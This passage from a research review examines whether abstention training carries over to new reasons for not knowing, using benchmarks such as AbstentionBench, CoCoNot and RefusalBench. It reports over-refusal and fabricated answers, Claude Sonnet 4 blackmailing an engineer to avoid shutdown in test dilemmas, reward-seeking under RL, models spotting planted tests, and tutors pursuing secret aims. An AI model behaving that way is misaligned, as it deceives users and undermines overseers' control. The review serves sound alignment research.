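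Using rewards instead of examples doesn't remove misleading cues either. Song and colleagues included an instruction in every SUM problem to say "I don't know" when unsure, so the reward couldn't favour a general habit of abstaining over one that depends on the instruction. The model that stopped abstaining when researchers removed such an instruction had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

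None of these studies trains copies of the same model on the same cases, one with rewards and one with examples, and then tests both on a new reason for not knowing, along with answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* comes closest to giving both methods the same training problems, but it compares them only on familiar kinds of question. Gul and colleagues test on a different dataset, but only for gaps in factual knowledge.

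## Does caution carry over to other kinds of unanswerable request?

A model that has learned to admit it doesn't know a footballer's birthplace may still guess a drug dose for a dog when the user hasn't given its weight. Hardly any researchers have run the exact test needed to check this, which is to train a model on questions it can't answer for one reason, then test it on questions it can't answer for another, mixed with similar questions that it can answer.

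Most published figures are scores for finished models. They show which requests models handle badly, but a good score could come from generalization or from training on similar requests. Experiments that compare models before and after known training are better evidence about generalization, but there are far fewer of them.

### Uneven scores across six scenarios

Kirichenko and colleagues sort AbstentionBench's datasets into six scenarios. Three are unknown answers, false premises and subjective questions. A fourth, "stale", covers questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training. The last two cover missing information: underspecified context, where a passage or problem lacks a fact needed to answer, and underspecified intent, where the user's meaning is unclear, for example because a question about a law doesn't name the country.

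Three of the datasets adapt problems from existing maths and science tests. Each problem appears in two versions, one intact and one with everything before the final question deleted. A model would gain nothing by simply declining hard problems, because the answerable and unanswerable versions end with the same question.

Recall varied widely between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on a small set of unknowable questions but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers had removed the description of the patient. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Qwen2.5 32B had the best average, 71%, ahead of much larger commercial models. Precision was high on most datasets, so these models mostly erred by answering when they should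 have abstained.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for three later commercial models, all since replaced by newer versions. The table shows abstention recall on one dataset from each scenario, using the paper's scenario labels.

| Scenario (dataset) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown (Known Unknowns) | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Underspecified intent (BBQ) | 100% | 84% | 96% |
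| Subjective (KUQ, controversial questions) | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Stale (FreshQA) | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| Underspecified context (UMWP) | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise (QAQA) | 56% | 59% | 67% |

All three models still missed about a third or more of both the false premises and the flawed maths problems. The samples seem to have been small, because most of the percentages are consistent with about 20 to 60 unanswerable questions per dataset. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little.

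The FreshQA row may also be misleading. AbstentionBench counts a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after the models it first tested were trained. A model trained on text from 2025 could give the new answer. If the *TIAR* test kept the original labels, some of GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3's "missed" abstentions were probably correct answers.

### CoCoNot and a gap in the training data

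*Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had proposed a similar list of reasons. It introduces CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. The dataset covers incomplete requests (with a false premise or a missing detail), unsupported requests (such as those about recent events), indeterminate requests (such as matters of opinion), humanizing requests (which treat the model as a person) and unsafe requests. Leading models of the time complied with as many as 30% of the incomplete and unsupported requests. When asked to draw a diagram of the human nervous system, GPT-4 wrote a description without mentioning that it couldn't draw.

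CoCoNot also has a contrast set of harmless requests that resemble ones a model should decline, such as how to break into the car detailing business. Ai2 fine-tuned Tülu 2 7B, an open model, on the requests that call for noncompliance. The best method adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and it made the model decline more of the requests it should while preserving its general abilities. Preference training on the contrast set then reduced wrongful refusals further.

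These results provide little evidence about whether a model will decline requests for reasons it wasn't trained on. Ai2 divided its queries into a training set and a test set, so the model had already practised the kinds of request in the test, and Ai2 describes no experiment that left a category out of training. Ai2 did find improvement on an outside collection of harmful requests, but the training categories also included unsafe requests.

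Tülu 3, a later series of Ai2 models, unintentionally provides something closer to a held-out category. Its training data included CoCoNot's training set along with much ordinary material. Ai2 released the model after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure what each stage changed. The 70-billion-parameter version's average recall was 49% for the base model, 57% after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference training and 66% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

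Recall rose in most scenarios, but on questions with underspecified context it fell below the base model's level, dropping sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few prompts of this kind. CoCoNot's requests with missing details mostly leave the user's meaning unclear, whereas these tests remove a fact from a passage or a maths problem. Training on unclear requests apparently did not prevent the decline on problems with missing facts.

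As in Wang and colleagues' experiments with fictional people, much of the other training data may have taught the model to answer the kind of question that lacked refusals. But nobody deliberately removed a category in the Tülu comparison, so it is not a controlled experiment. Some of the base model's "abstentions" may also have been rambling responses that never reached an answer. The gains in the other scenarios are partly on familiar material, because AbstentionBench includes parts of CoCoNot.

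### Reasoning training lowers recall

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models had lower average recall than the ordinary models that developers had built them from. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, which might be expected to help them notice that a fact is missing. DeepSeek R1 Distill had a recall of 46%, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 had 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. Both reasoning models were slightly more accurate than the originals on questions with answers.

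The decline extended to maths and science, the subjects in which these models had trained most heavily. When a maths problem lacked information, s1.1 made up the missing part and solved the problem anyway. Raising its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) improved its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes worsened it. Its reasoning often included doubts that were missing from its final answer. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. On science questions, its abstention rate was 63% at the low reasoning setting, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

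To isolate the effect of the reward, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, fine-tuned several models on worked maths solutions, then tested them on AbstentionBench before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Abstention recall fell by 2 to 4 points in three Qwen3 models and by 17 points in a weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the training problems concerned false premises or opinions, so the readiness to answer that the models learned from maths had spread to other subjects and other reasons for not knowing.

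A system prompt can offset part of this. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that described when the model should hold back, and it raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. Ai2 had earlier found less consistent results with a similar prompt, which helped most with unsafe and humanizing requests but sometimes made models comply more often with requests in the other categories.

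### Training on some reasons and testing on many

Li and colleagues also tested abstention training directly. After the maths training, they gave models further reinforcement learning on about 5,000 items, some answerable, some with too little information and some with false premises. AbstentionBench then tested these models on a much wider range of requests.

Li and colleagues report recall, precision and the share of all questions on which each model abstained. These figures are enough to calculate the false-abstention rate and d′. The inviting prompt in the table explicitly told the model to abstain when appropriate.

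| Qwen3 model and prompt | Before: recall / false abstentions | d′ | After: recall / false abstentions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 43% / 4% | 1.62 | 48% / 5% | 1.56 |
| 4B, inviting | 63% / 10% | 1.62 | 72% / 18% | 1.51 |
| 8B, ordinary | 47% / 5% | 1.56 | 51% / 6% | 1.54 |
| 8B, inviting | 61% / 8% | 1.67 | 67% / 12% | 1.62 |
| 14B, ordinary | 45% / 3% | 1.75 | 47% / 4% | 1.73 |
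| 14B, inviting | 50% / 4% | 1.79 | 55% / 5% | 1.79 |

Recall and the F1 scores that Li and colleagues emphasise rose in every row, but d′ never rose. Across this broad set of requests, the abstention training seems to have made the models more reluctant to answer without making them better at recognising what they couldn't answer. The figures pool many datasets, so an improvement in one scenario could hide a loss in another.

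Two other forms of training did better, although neither included examples of abstaining. In the method Li and colleagues propose, the model first practises judging which of two solutions to the same maths problem is more trustworthy, using about 70,000 pairs, and then receives the usual maths training. With the ordinary prompt, this gave d′ values of 1.71, 1.75 and 1.84 for the three model sizes, compared with 1.62, 1.56 and 1.75 for the usual training alone. Adding about 70,000 more worked solutions instead gave 1.68, 1.69 and 1.78, so the comparisons may account for only part of the gain. Learning to follow an argument carefully might help a model notice missing facts and false premises in any subject. The improvements are small, though, and Li and colleagues suspect that errors in AbstentionBench's labels lower all the scores.

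They also tried supervised fine-tuning on roughly 23,000 unanswerable maths problems mixed with 57,000 answerable ones. The resulting model had a higher F1 on AbstentionBench than the version trained on comparisons, but it answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly. With the inviting prompt, the 14B model got 68% of them right, compared with 84% for the version trained on comparisons. With the ordinary prompt, the figures were 77% and 85%. The caution learned from maths had spread widely, including to questions that had answers.

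The 5,000-item abstention training looks better on a separate test of 458 questions, each with several retrieved passages. For some questions, the passages disagreed and there was no consensus, so the right response was to withhold a definite answer. The 4B model did this 32% of the time after maths training and 39% after the abstention training. Disagreement between sources was apparently a new reason for abstaining. This time the extra caution barely affected accuracy, which went from 77% to 76% when the passages agreed and from 57% to 58% when some were merely out of date. However, the base model had withheld an answer 42% of the time before any of this training, so the abstention training may have restored a tendency that the maths training had suppressed.

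An experiment by Pan, Zhao and colleagues could have been an even better test, but they give no scores for the untrained models, so the effect of the training is unknown. They used reinforcement learning to train models on just 656 factual questions, all of which had answers, though the models didn't know many of them. The training method, TIAR, adjusts the benefit of abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed. They then tested the models on all six AbstentionBench scenarios, only one or two of which resemble a gap in knowledge.

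Comparing the five training methods in *TIAR* gives only weak evidence on whether caution carries over. With Llama-3.1-8B, recall on false premises was between 46% and 47% for every method, so the choice of method seems to have hardly mattered. With Qwen3-8B, it was between 88% and 90% for four methods and 71% for the fifth, which fine-tuned the model only on correct responses. Precision was about the same throughout. The four methods may have taught Qwen a caution that carried over from forgotten facts to false premises, or the fifth may have damaged the model, whose accuracy on answerable questions in the same dataset was also about 15 points lower.

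*Abstain-R1* reports a similar trade-off in its results by subject. Refusals of unanswerable questions about world knowledge rose sharply, while accuracy on answerable ones fell slightly and false refusals rose modestly. This test was less demanding because the model's supervised examples had come from parts of AbstentionBench.

### Documents with altered evidence

The remaining tests move away from plain questions. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study could answer, each paired with a passage that contained the answer. Language models then followed 176 instructions for altering the questions or passages to introduce six kinds of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't support. For example,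 an altered passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or contain two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income.

Each defect comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a careful reader can still work out the answer, so the model should give it. At the other two, the model should refuse. The mild versions are good controls because they contain the same kind of defect as the unanswerable cases, so a model that refused whenever it detected anything odd would fail them. The researchers kept an alteration only if every model that checked it approved it. A human expert accepted 93% of a sample.

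A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right defect. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 73%. In a harder version with several documents per question, it scored 36%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47%. Neither larger size nor longer reasoning reliably improved results.

GPT-4o's results show why the mild versions matter. It missed only 4% of the cases it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished the two, was therefore below 1.5. It named the right defect in only 54% of cases, so it often refused for the wrong reason or without identifying the problem.

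All of these scores come from finished models, and the prompt listed the possible reasons for refusing, which real users rarely do. Generating new test cases prevents a model from having memorized them, but its developer may still have trained it on other documents with contradictions or missing facts.

Relevant-looking text can make abstention harder even when no one has altered the evidence. Each question in DeclineCraft, the Minecraft test, opens with a short scenario about a player. When Thakur and colleagues removed these scenarios and retested ten models, correct abstentions rose from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. Every model improved, and the models attempted almost as many of the answerable questions as before. Tests that ask questions without background would miss this weakness. The scenarios came from older wiki pages, and for 71% of the unanswerable questions, the search retrieved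 one of the passages behind the scenario. The models may have taken this familiar background as a sign that the answer was there too.

### Missing tools and missing details

Many systems can call tools, small programs that do things like look up the weather or check a flight. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) built 575 tasks that a model could complete with the tools provided. They then removed a necessary tool from each task, and separately deleted key details from the requests to make 599 underspecified versions. For example, someone might ask for a translation of "my name" without giving the name, and a model might wrongly translate the words "my name".

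The researchers asked each model whether it had the right tools, or enough information, to do the task. "No" and "I don't know" both counted as noticing the problem. The table gives the share of these responses, which are false alarms in the first column. The last column covers tasks where a person couldn't easily stand in for the missing tool.

| Model | Complete tasks | Missing details | Missing tool, hard to replace |
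|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 18% | 9% |
| Qwen 72B | 6% | 8% | 5% |

Claude was the best at detecting problems, but it detected a much larger share of the missing tools (most of them) than of the missing details (fewer than half). Qwen reported a problem about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. Among three sizes of Llama model, the middle one detected the most problems.

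The models also didn't always stop when they noticed a problem. Treviño and colleagues told them that a plain "no" would end the task. Claude expressed doubt about 42% of the underspecified requests but gave up on only 8%.

Some of the low scores may be unfair to the models. On 33% of the underspecified requests, GPT-4o reported that it had enough information and then completed the task successfully, according to the automatic graders. The deleted detail may not have been essential in those cases, or the graders may have accepted a reasonable guess. The models date from 2024 and their developers had not trained them for this experiment, so the scores are better evidence of how difficult the cases are than of transfer. The improvement that *AgentAbstain* found between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is no better evidence of transfer, because the test can't show which change in training caused it.

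### Questions that a picture cannot answer

In controlled experiments reported in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three models that accept pictures as well as text. The 10,000 training examples and 900 test questions all concerned things the picture couldn't settle. They fell into four groups: questions that needed outside context, questions with false premises, subjective or philosophical questions, and vague descriptions.

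After supervised fine-tuning, refusals of the test questions rose from 14% to 88% in the smallest model, and from 27% to 90% and from 35% to 95% in the other two. The test prompts contained no instruction to refuse, so trained abstention doesn't always depend on one. In the reinforcement learning experiment, by contrast, abstention disappeared when the instruction was removed.

But many responses were muddled. Up to 31% of the smallest model's responses combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. The model had learned to write the words of a refusal more reliably than it had learned to withhold an answer. SimPO, a preference training method, changed behaviour much less, raising refusals when no instruction was given by only 1 to 6 points.

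Suresh and colleagues used two controls. They asked each model to describe each of the 176 test pictures, and no version refused. They also tested the models on 650 questions from MMMU, an exam that combines text and images, and found no clear change in accuracy. Together these results rule out blanket refusal. The description requests are a weak control on their own because they are so unlike the test questions. A model could learn to decline every question about a person's motives or an object's history, even when the picture answers it, and still describe every picture. A better control would ask the same sort of question about pictures that contain the evidence needed to answer it.

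Easy control questions can hide a loss, as a related experiment shows. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) measures what happens to correct answers when a model first learns a task and then learns to abstain. After plain abstention training, the model lost correct answers to 106 (2%) of the 4,850 questions it had answered correctly both before and after learning the task, and to 34 (60%) of the 57 it had only just learned to answer. On a test made up mostly of firmly established knowledge, the loss would be about 3%, which would hide the damage to recent learning. The newly learned group is small, and its questions were probably harder. A more careful training method lost only 2 of the 57, so the damage was largely avoidable.

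Suresh and colleagues used the same four categories in training and testing, so their experiment shows generalization to new pictures but not to a new reason for abstaining. Their work on activations hints at differences between the reasons. They built a single direction from examples that the untrained models had naturally refused or answered, balanced across the four categories, and added it to the models' activations. Without any instruction, this increased refusals by 4 to 8 points overall but by only about 2 points on subjective and philosophical questions.

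### Judgements with no formally right answer

In the maths experiments, a program could check the answer. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) instead trained a model to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim. Each prompt contains a statistically flawed analysis and an instruction to act on it, with no invitation to criticise it. One flaw is survivorship, where the data include only the cases that lasted. For example, an analysis of successful companies can't show what made them succeed if it leaves out failed companies that did the same things.

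Yin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 1,063 prompts paired with suitable responses, then used reinforcement learning with another model as the judge. A placebo version received the same data during fine-tuning, but with the responses shuffled so that they no longer matched the prompts. Yin also used a reasoning model of the same size, with no special training, as a comparison.

| Model | Correctly rejects flawed analyses | Wrongly rejects sound claims |
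|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning model | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on shuffled responses | 5% | 91.1% |

The trained model improved on both measures, which a change of threshold can't explain. The placebo result shows that training on many refusals isn't enough to produce this improvement. When the refusals didn't match their prompts, the model rejected nearly everything, presumably with objections that belonged to other analyses.

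Other results suggest that training brought out an ability the model already had. When a prompt explicitly asked whether a claim held up, the original model correctly rejected 75% to 85% of the flawed ones. Its rejection rate fell to 25% only when it was told to act. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the rate to 100%, so reinforcement learning could not improve it further.

It is much less clear how far this caution would extend to other kinds of request. The test used the same eight types of task as the training, and the 40 scored responses were repeated attempts at those eight tasks. Of the 281 sound claims, Yin explicitly held out only five. The trained model also almost never checked the numbers in an analysis, even though its rejections named the right flaw. It may have learned to recognize how eight kinds of flawed analysis are usually described. Trying the model on a flaw left out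 of training, along with sound claims that resemble it, would test whether the model had learned to assess if evidence supports a conclusion.

### What developers' own tests can show

System cards contain some of the few results on whether the largest models admit ignorance. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports a sharp drop in deceptive responses about missing images, which is good evidence that the training worked for the cases it covered. The smaller improvement on AbstentionBench is much harder to interpret.

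Training on missing images and disabled web tools might have produced the gain by teaching the model to notice false premises and missing details. Or OpenAI might have trained it on such requests as well. AbstentionBench consists of public datasets, and a developer could train on similar questions without using the test itself. Outsiders know that Tülu was trained on CoCoNot because Ai2 published its list of training data. They can't check which scenarios were new to a commercial model, so even a perfect score on all six would not show that caution had carried over from one to another.

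## What training cases and tests honest abstention needs

Outsiders can't tell which kinds of request are new to a commercial model, but its developer can make sure some are by keeping them out of training. The developer also has to decide which differences between requests the training should cover. These include differences in subject, wording, format and the reason for not knowing, as well as the difference between each unanswerable request and similar-looking ones that have an answer.

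Researchers don't seem to have directly compared training on more subjects with training on more reasons for abstaining. They could train two copies of one model on the same number of examples, covering more subjects for one copy and more reasons for the other. Existing experiments mostly vary one thing at a time, on different models, so any ranking is a judgement.

### What the cases should cover

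Answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones probably matter most. Suppose that every training request about a drug dose for a dog leaves out the dog's weight and gets a refusal. A model could then fit the data perfectly by refusing all questions about doses. To rule this out, the training data must also include requests that give the weight, paired with answers.

The next priority is probably to cover the different reasons for abstaining. The 7B model that learned to detect wrong dates in TimeQA still failed to detect most multiple-choice questions with no correct option. Tülu 3 got worse at detecting missing facts while it improved in most other scenarios. If training leaves out a reason, developers should expect the model to keep guessing in those cases, especially if the rest of the training data contains many answers to that kind of question.

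The invitation to abstain matters more than any other wording in the prompt. One model stopped abstaining when researchers removed the invitation, although half of its training prompts had lacked it. Suresh and colleagues' models, by contrast, refused most unanswerable questions about pictures even though the test prompts contained no invitation. A developer can at least include many training prompts without an invitation and make sure admitting ignorance is the right response there too. With reinforcement learning, the model may also need to see some written examples first.

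Moving to new subjects seems to increase false abstentions more than it reduces recall. R-Tuning's replacement version kept its recall on new subjects, but its false abstentions tripled. If that pattern is common, a developer who adds a subject should add questions the model can answer as well as more refusals.

Transfer between formats is the least understood. An and colleagues trained models on short trivia questions, and the models also became more selective when answering from a passage, so the training can carry over to a new format. But no one seems to have trained a model on single questions and then tested whether it admits ignorance late in a long conversation, with answerable questions at the same point for comparison.

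Training must include a kind of case often enough for the model to learn from it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which a familiar tool usually works, but the player sometimes has to switch to another. Reinforcement learning generally made models better at deciding when to switch. On held-out problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. But when games that called for a switch were rare, training strengthened the habit of using the familiar tool and left the models worse than before training.

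These games don't involve admitting ignorance, but in most training data, answering plays the role of the familiar tool. A few missing-tool requests among a million ordinary ones might therefore do nothing, or might even make the model readier to answer. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues' models hardly changed when only 1% of the maths problems were unsolvable. But a developer can't just add as many such cases as possible, because the model trained on a set of questions that was half unanswerable went on to abstain on everything.

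### The same question with and without its evidence

The closest answerable match for an unanswerable question is the same question supplied with what the model needs to answer it. Both versions have the same topic and phrasing, so the model can't rely on either to decide whether to answer or abstain.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, trained models this way to answer from supplied documents. They made three versions of each question:

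1. The documents that support the correct answer. The model should answer.
2. The same documents, plus distractors that are related to the question but don't support the answer. The model should still answer.
3. The distractors alone. The model should reply "Insufficient information."

The second version stops the model from treating distractors as a sign to abstain. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, each the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right response. The two answering losses each have weight 1, and the abstention loss has weight 0.5.

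They used 2,147 of these triplets, most from questions that require combining several facts. They tested Qwen3-8B on 863 new questions, each with and without its supporting documents. They also trained versions with one part of the training changed, to find out which parts mattered. The table shows results averaged across four datasets.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | With support: answers correctly | Without support: answers anyway |
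|---|---|---|
| None, but an instruction to abstain | 30% | 33% |
| Answers only | 66% | 100% |
| Abstentions only | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, plus abstentions on random documents | 66% | 67% |
| Full matched triplets | 66% | 0% |

The version in the fourth row is the most informative. It learned from as many abstentions as the full method, but the documents in its abstention examples came from other questions. It still answered two thirds of the unsupported questions, and 99% of those on TriviaQA. It had probably learned to spot documents on the wrong topic, which was all those examples required. The distractors in the test were on the right topic, so that cue was often missing. Li and colleagues conclude instead that it had learned a generic association with refusal, but a generic readiness to refuse should also have reduced its correct answers, and it lost almost none.

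The full method gave almost the same result with Llama and Mistral models of similar size. It also worked when a different search method chose the documents, with the Qwen model answering only 0.1% of the unsupported questions.

When the researchers gave the model one genuine supporting document but removed the others that the question required, it answered 83% of the time instead of abstaining, even though this case seems only slightly different from its training examples. It also answered 77% of questions where a new template expressed the lack of information, and 99% where the lack depended on negation. Every abstention example in training had lacked all of the supporting documents, so the model could succeed by checking whether any such document was there, without judging whether the documents were enough.

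The model also didn't learn to recognize its own mistakes. It abstained on almost none of the questions that came with supporting documents, yet it got only 66% of them right by a strict comparison with the reference answer. For most of the rest, it must have had the evidence and still given a wrong answer, or one worded differently from the reference. It also learned to answer from the documents, so it would probably decline when they lack the answer, even if it remembers it. This suits a system that has to justify its answers from a company's files, but a general assistant that did the same would withhold facts it knows.

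### Training the moment to switch

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, included the case where the matched triplets failed. They paired each question with four contexts that contain increasing amounts of evidence. The first has nothing useful. The second has part of the evidence, such as a document about the right person that lacks a necessary fact. The third has just enough to answer, and the fourth adds redundant or harmless material. The model should abstain on the first two and answer on the last two.

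For each context, the researchers compute a score *s*, the logarithm of the probability that the model starts its answer correctly minus the logarithm of the probability that it abstains. A positive score means that the model prefers to answer. Besides ordinary fine-tuning on the right responses, they add a penalty for the step from partial to sufficient evidence:

max(0, *m* + *s*₂) + max(0, *m* − *s*₃)

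Here *s*₂ is the score with partial evidence, *s*₃ is the score with just enough, and *m* is a margin. If *m* is 1 and the scores are −0.4 and 2, the penalty is 0.6. The model makes the right choice both times, but with partial evidence it is too close to answering. Other penalties discourage the model from answering earlier in the chain, from losing confidence when redundant material appears, and from abstaining on ordinary answerable questions.

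The training set for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had 2,400 questions with four contexts each, or 9,600 contexts in total. Three comparison methods used the same questions. One trained only on the contexts with enough evidence. Another adapted R-Tuning by labelling contexts "sure" or "unsure". The third, based on a method called SEAL, used all four contexts and taught the model a special rejection token, but left out the penalty for the switch.

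| Method | Abstains before evidence suffices | Prefers to answer once it suffices | Switches at the right step | Answers new unanswerable questions | Abstains on ordinary answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 77.8% | 0% |
| R-Tuning style | 90.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| SEAL style | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.1% | 10.1% | 23.6% |
| Evidence-sufficiency training | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 9.5% | 23.4% |

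Sato and colleagues emphasise that their method switched at the right step most often and answered the fewest unanswerable questions, but its lead over the SEAL-style method is tiny and comes from one small model and one training run. When redundant material appeared, the SEAL-style model kept its preference for answering 90% of the time, compared with 72% for theirs. If the last two columns are treated as a miss rate and a false-abstention rate, d′ is about 2.0 for both methods.

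The large difference is between these two methods and training on answers alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from training on insufficient contexts alongside sufficient ones. The form of the labels also matters. The R-Tuning-style model was trained on the same four contexts but often kept abstaining after the evidence became sufficient.

A model probably has to be trained on partial evidence to handle it, though Li and colleagues and Sato and colleagues used different models and tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. This training also seems to make models abstain when they should answer. The matched-triplet model almost never abstained when the evidence was there, while the models trained on growing evidence wrongly abstained on nearly a quarter of ordinary questions. Judging whether evidence is enough is harder than noticing that there is none, and a small model will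 sometimes answer without enough evidence and sometimes abstain when it has enough. The "new" questions came from the same three datasets as the training, so this experiment can't show whether the judgement extends to other reasons for not knowing.

A developer could build similar pairs for most of these reasons. A question about when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* can be paired with one about when Twain wrote it. A request for a dog's dose that omits the dog's weight can be paired with one that includes it, and a task with a missing tool can be paired with the same task with the tool restored. Knowledge gaps are harder to pair because a developer can't delete one footballer's birthplace from a model without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues could make exact pairs only because they invented the people and controlled what the models had read. With a real model, the nearest substitute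 is a question in the same words about a similarly obscure footballer whose birthplace the model reliably gets right.

### Examples, principles and variety

Even a large set of pairs covers only some cases, so a developer might hope to teach the principle behind them instead, which the model could then apply to cases nobody thought of. The best experiments on this approach test ethical conduct and honesty about misbehaviour rather than admitted ignorance, so they can suggest what to try but can't show that it works for abstention.

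*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, the model took the unethical option 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant also reasoned about its values in the training responses, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

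The researchers got the same improvement by training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, where training on test-like cases had not helped. The quality of the reasoning was critical. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

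Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about the principles they should follow. Examples that fit several rules might therefore teach a model different rules depending on what it learned beforehand.

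The same design would work for abstention. A developer could train one of two copies of a model on documents explaining why a person should admit the limits of their knowledge and how to notice those limits, then train both copies on the same "I don't know" examples. If only the first copy abstained sensibly on new kinds of request, the explanation would have added something that the examples lacked.

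Principles may help less with abstention, however, because a model must detect that it doesn't know as well as be willing to say so. A model that blackmails an engineer usually has the information to recognize blackmail, so it only has to become unwilling. But a model won't learn from a document about honesty that its confident memory of Obama's birthplace is false. Principles might help most where models notice a problem and answer anyway, as reasoning models often do with flawed maths problems. Elsewhere, principles might just make a model more reluctant to answer.

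Varying the training data is the other way to get beyond the trained cases. Kutasov and colleagues added varied system prompts and tool descriptions to simple conversations used in reinforcement learning. Although the tools were of no use in those conversations, scores on the ethical dilemmas, where the model does use tools, improved somewhat faster. For abstention, this suggests varying features that shouldn't affect the decision, such as prompt length and the presence of tools, so that the model can't rely on them.

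Variety can also favour strategies the developer doesn't want. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some model traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will earn reward and does that. *Physics of RL* had proposed a similar hypothesis based on a toy model, in which enough variety could make reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even when it was very rare at the start.

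Varied abstention training should favour checking whether the model knows the answer over following a list of narrow rules, because checking works across environments. But guessing whether a question looks like one a developer planted as unanswerable may work just as well in training. The two strategies would lead to different behaviour on ordinary user requests, which show no sign of being a test. A developer can look for this difference by including unanswerable requests copied from real use, with their clutter and irrelevant detail, among the test cases.

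The source of the mistakes in the training data can also matter. In a spring 2026 project, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then says truthfully whether it lied. They compared two versions that differed only in the false answers, with one using answers GPT-4.1 never produced on its own (off-policy training) and the other using the model's own mistakes.

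They then had the models act as tutors with a secret aim, such as getting the user's email address, and asked them about it afterwards. The model trained on mistakes that weren't its own almost always admitted the aim when asked directly, while the one trained on its own mistakes did much worse. But on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 got right, the first model was wrong 48% of the time and the second 11%. Training on false statements had apparently made the first model more likely to produce them.

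Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in transfer and found little support for either, though they used one model and mostly one training run. R-Tuning and similar methods also base their labels on a model's own mistakes, so the result is a reason to check whether training on labels from other sources transfers further. Abstention training may not cause the same loss of accuracy, since an example of abstention need not contain a false statement. Still, a transfer test can mislead when used alone, because the better of the two trained models, judged only on honesty, was the one that had become wrong about half of what GPT-4.1 knew.

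### Why labels age

Labels that mark which facts a model doesn't know apply only to that model, and they become outdated as its training continues. Later training can add a missing fact, make a known fact easier to recall, or cause the model to forget something. It can therefore matter both when the developer collected the questions and when the model was last trained.

Old labels then do the same harm as labels made for another model. They train the model to deny knowing facts it has since learned and to assert facts it has forgotten. CRaFT discards some outdated refusals after its preliminary training, but it can't account for knowledge added in a later stage.

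Other labels go out of date because the system or the world changes. Connecting a model to a search engine makes many unanswerable requests answerable, and the question of who will host the 2050 Olympics will eventually have an answer. Labels based on supplied documents last longer because they depend on what the documents contain, not on what the model learned in training.

The practical remedy is to sample the model's answers again just before the abstention training, and to do that training late. It also helps to repeat the tests after every later stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths lowered abstention recall even on subjects it didn't cover, so a good result from before that stage would no longer apply to the finished model.

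### Leaving one kind out

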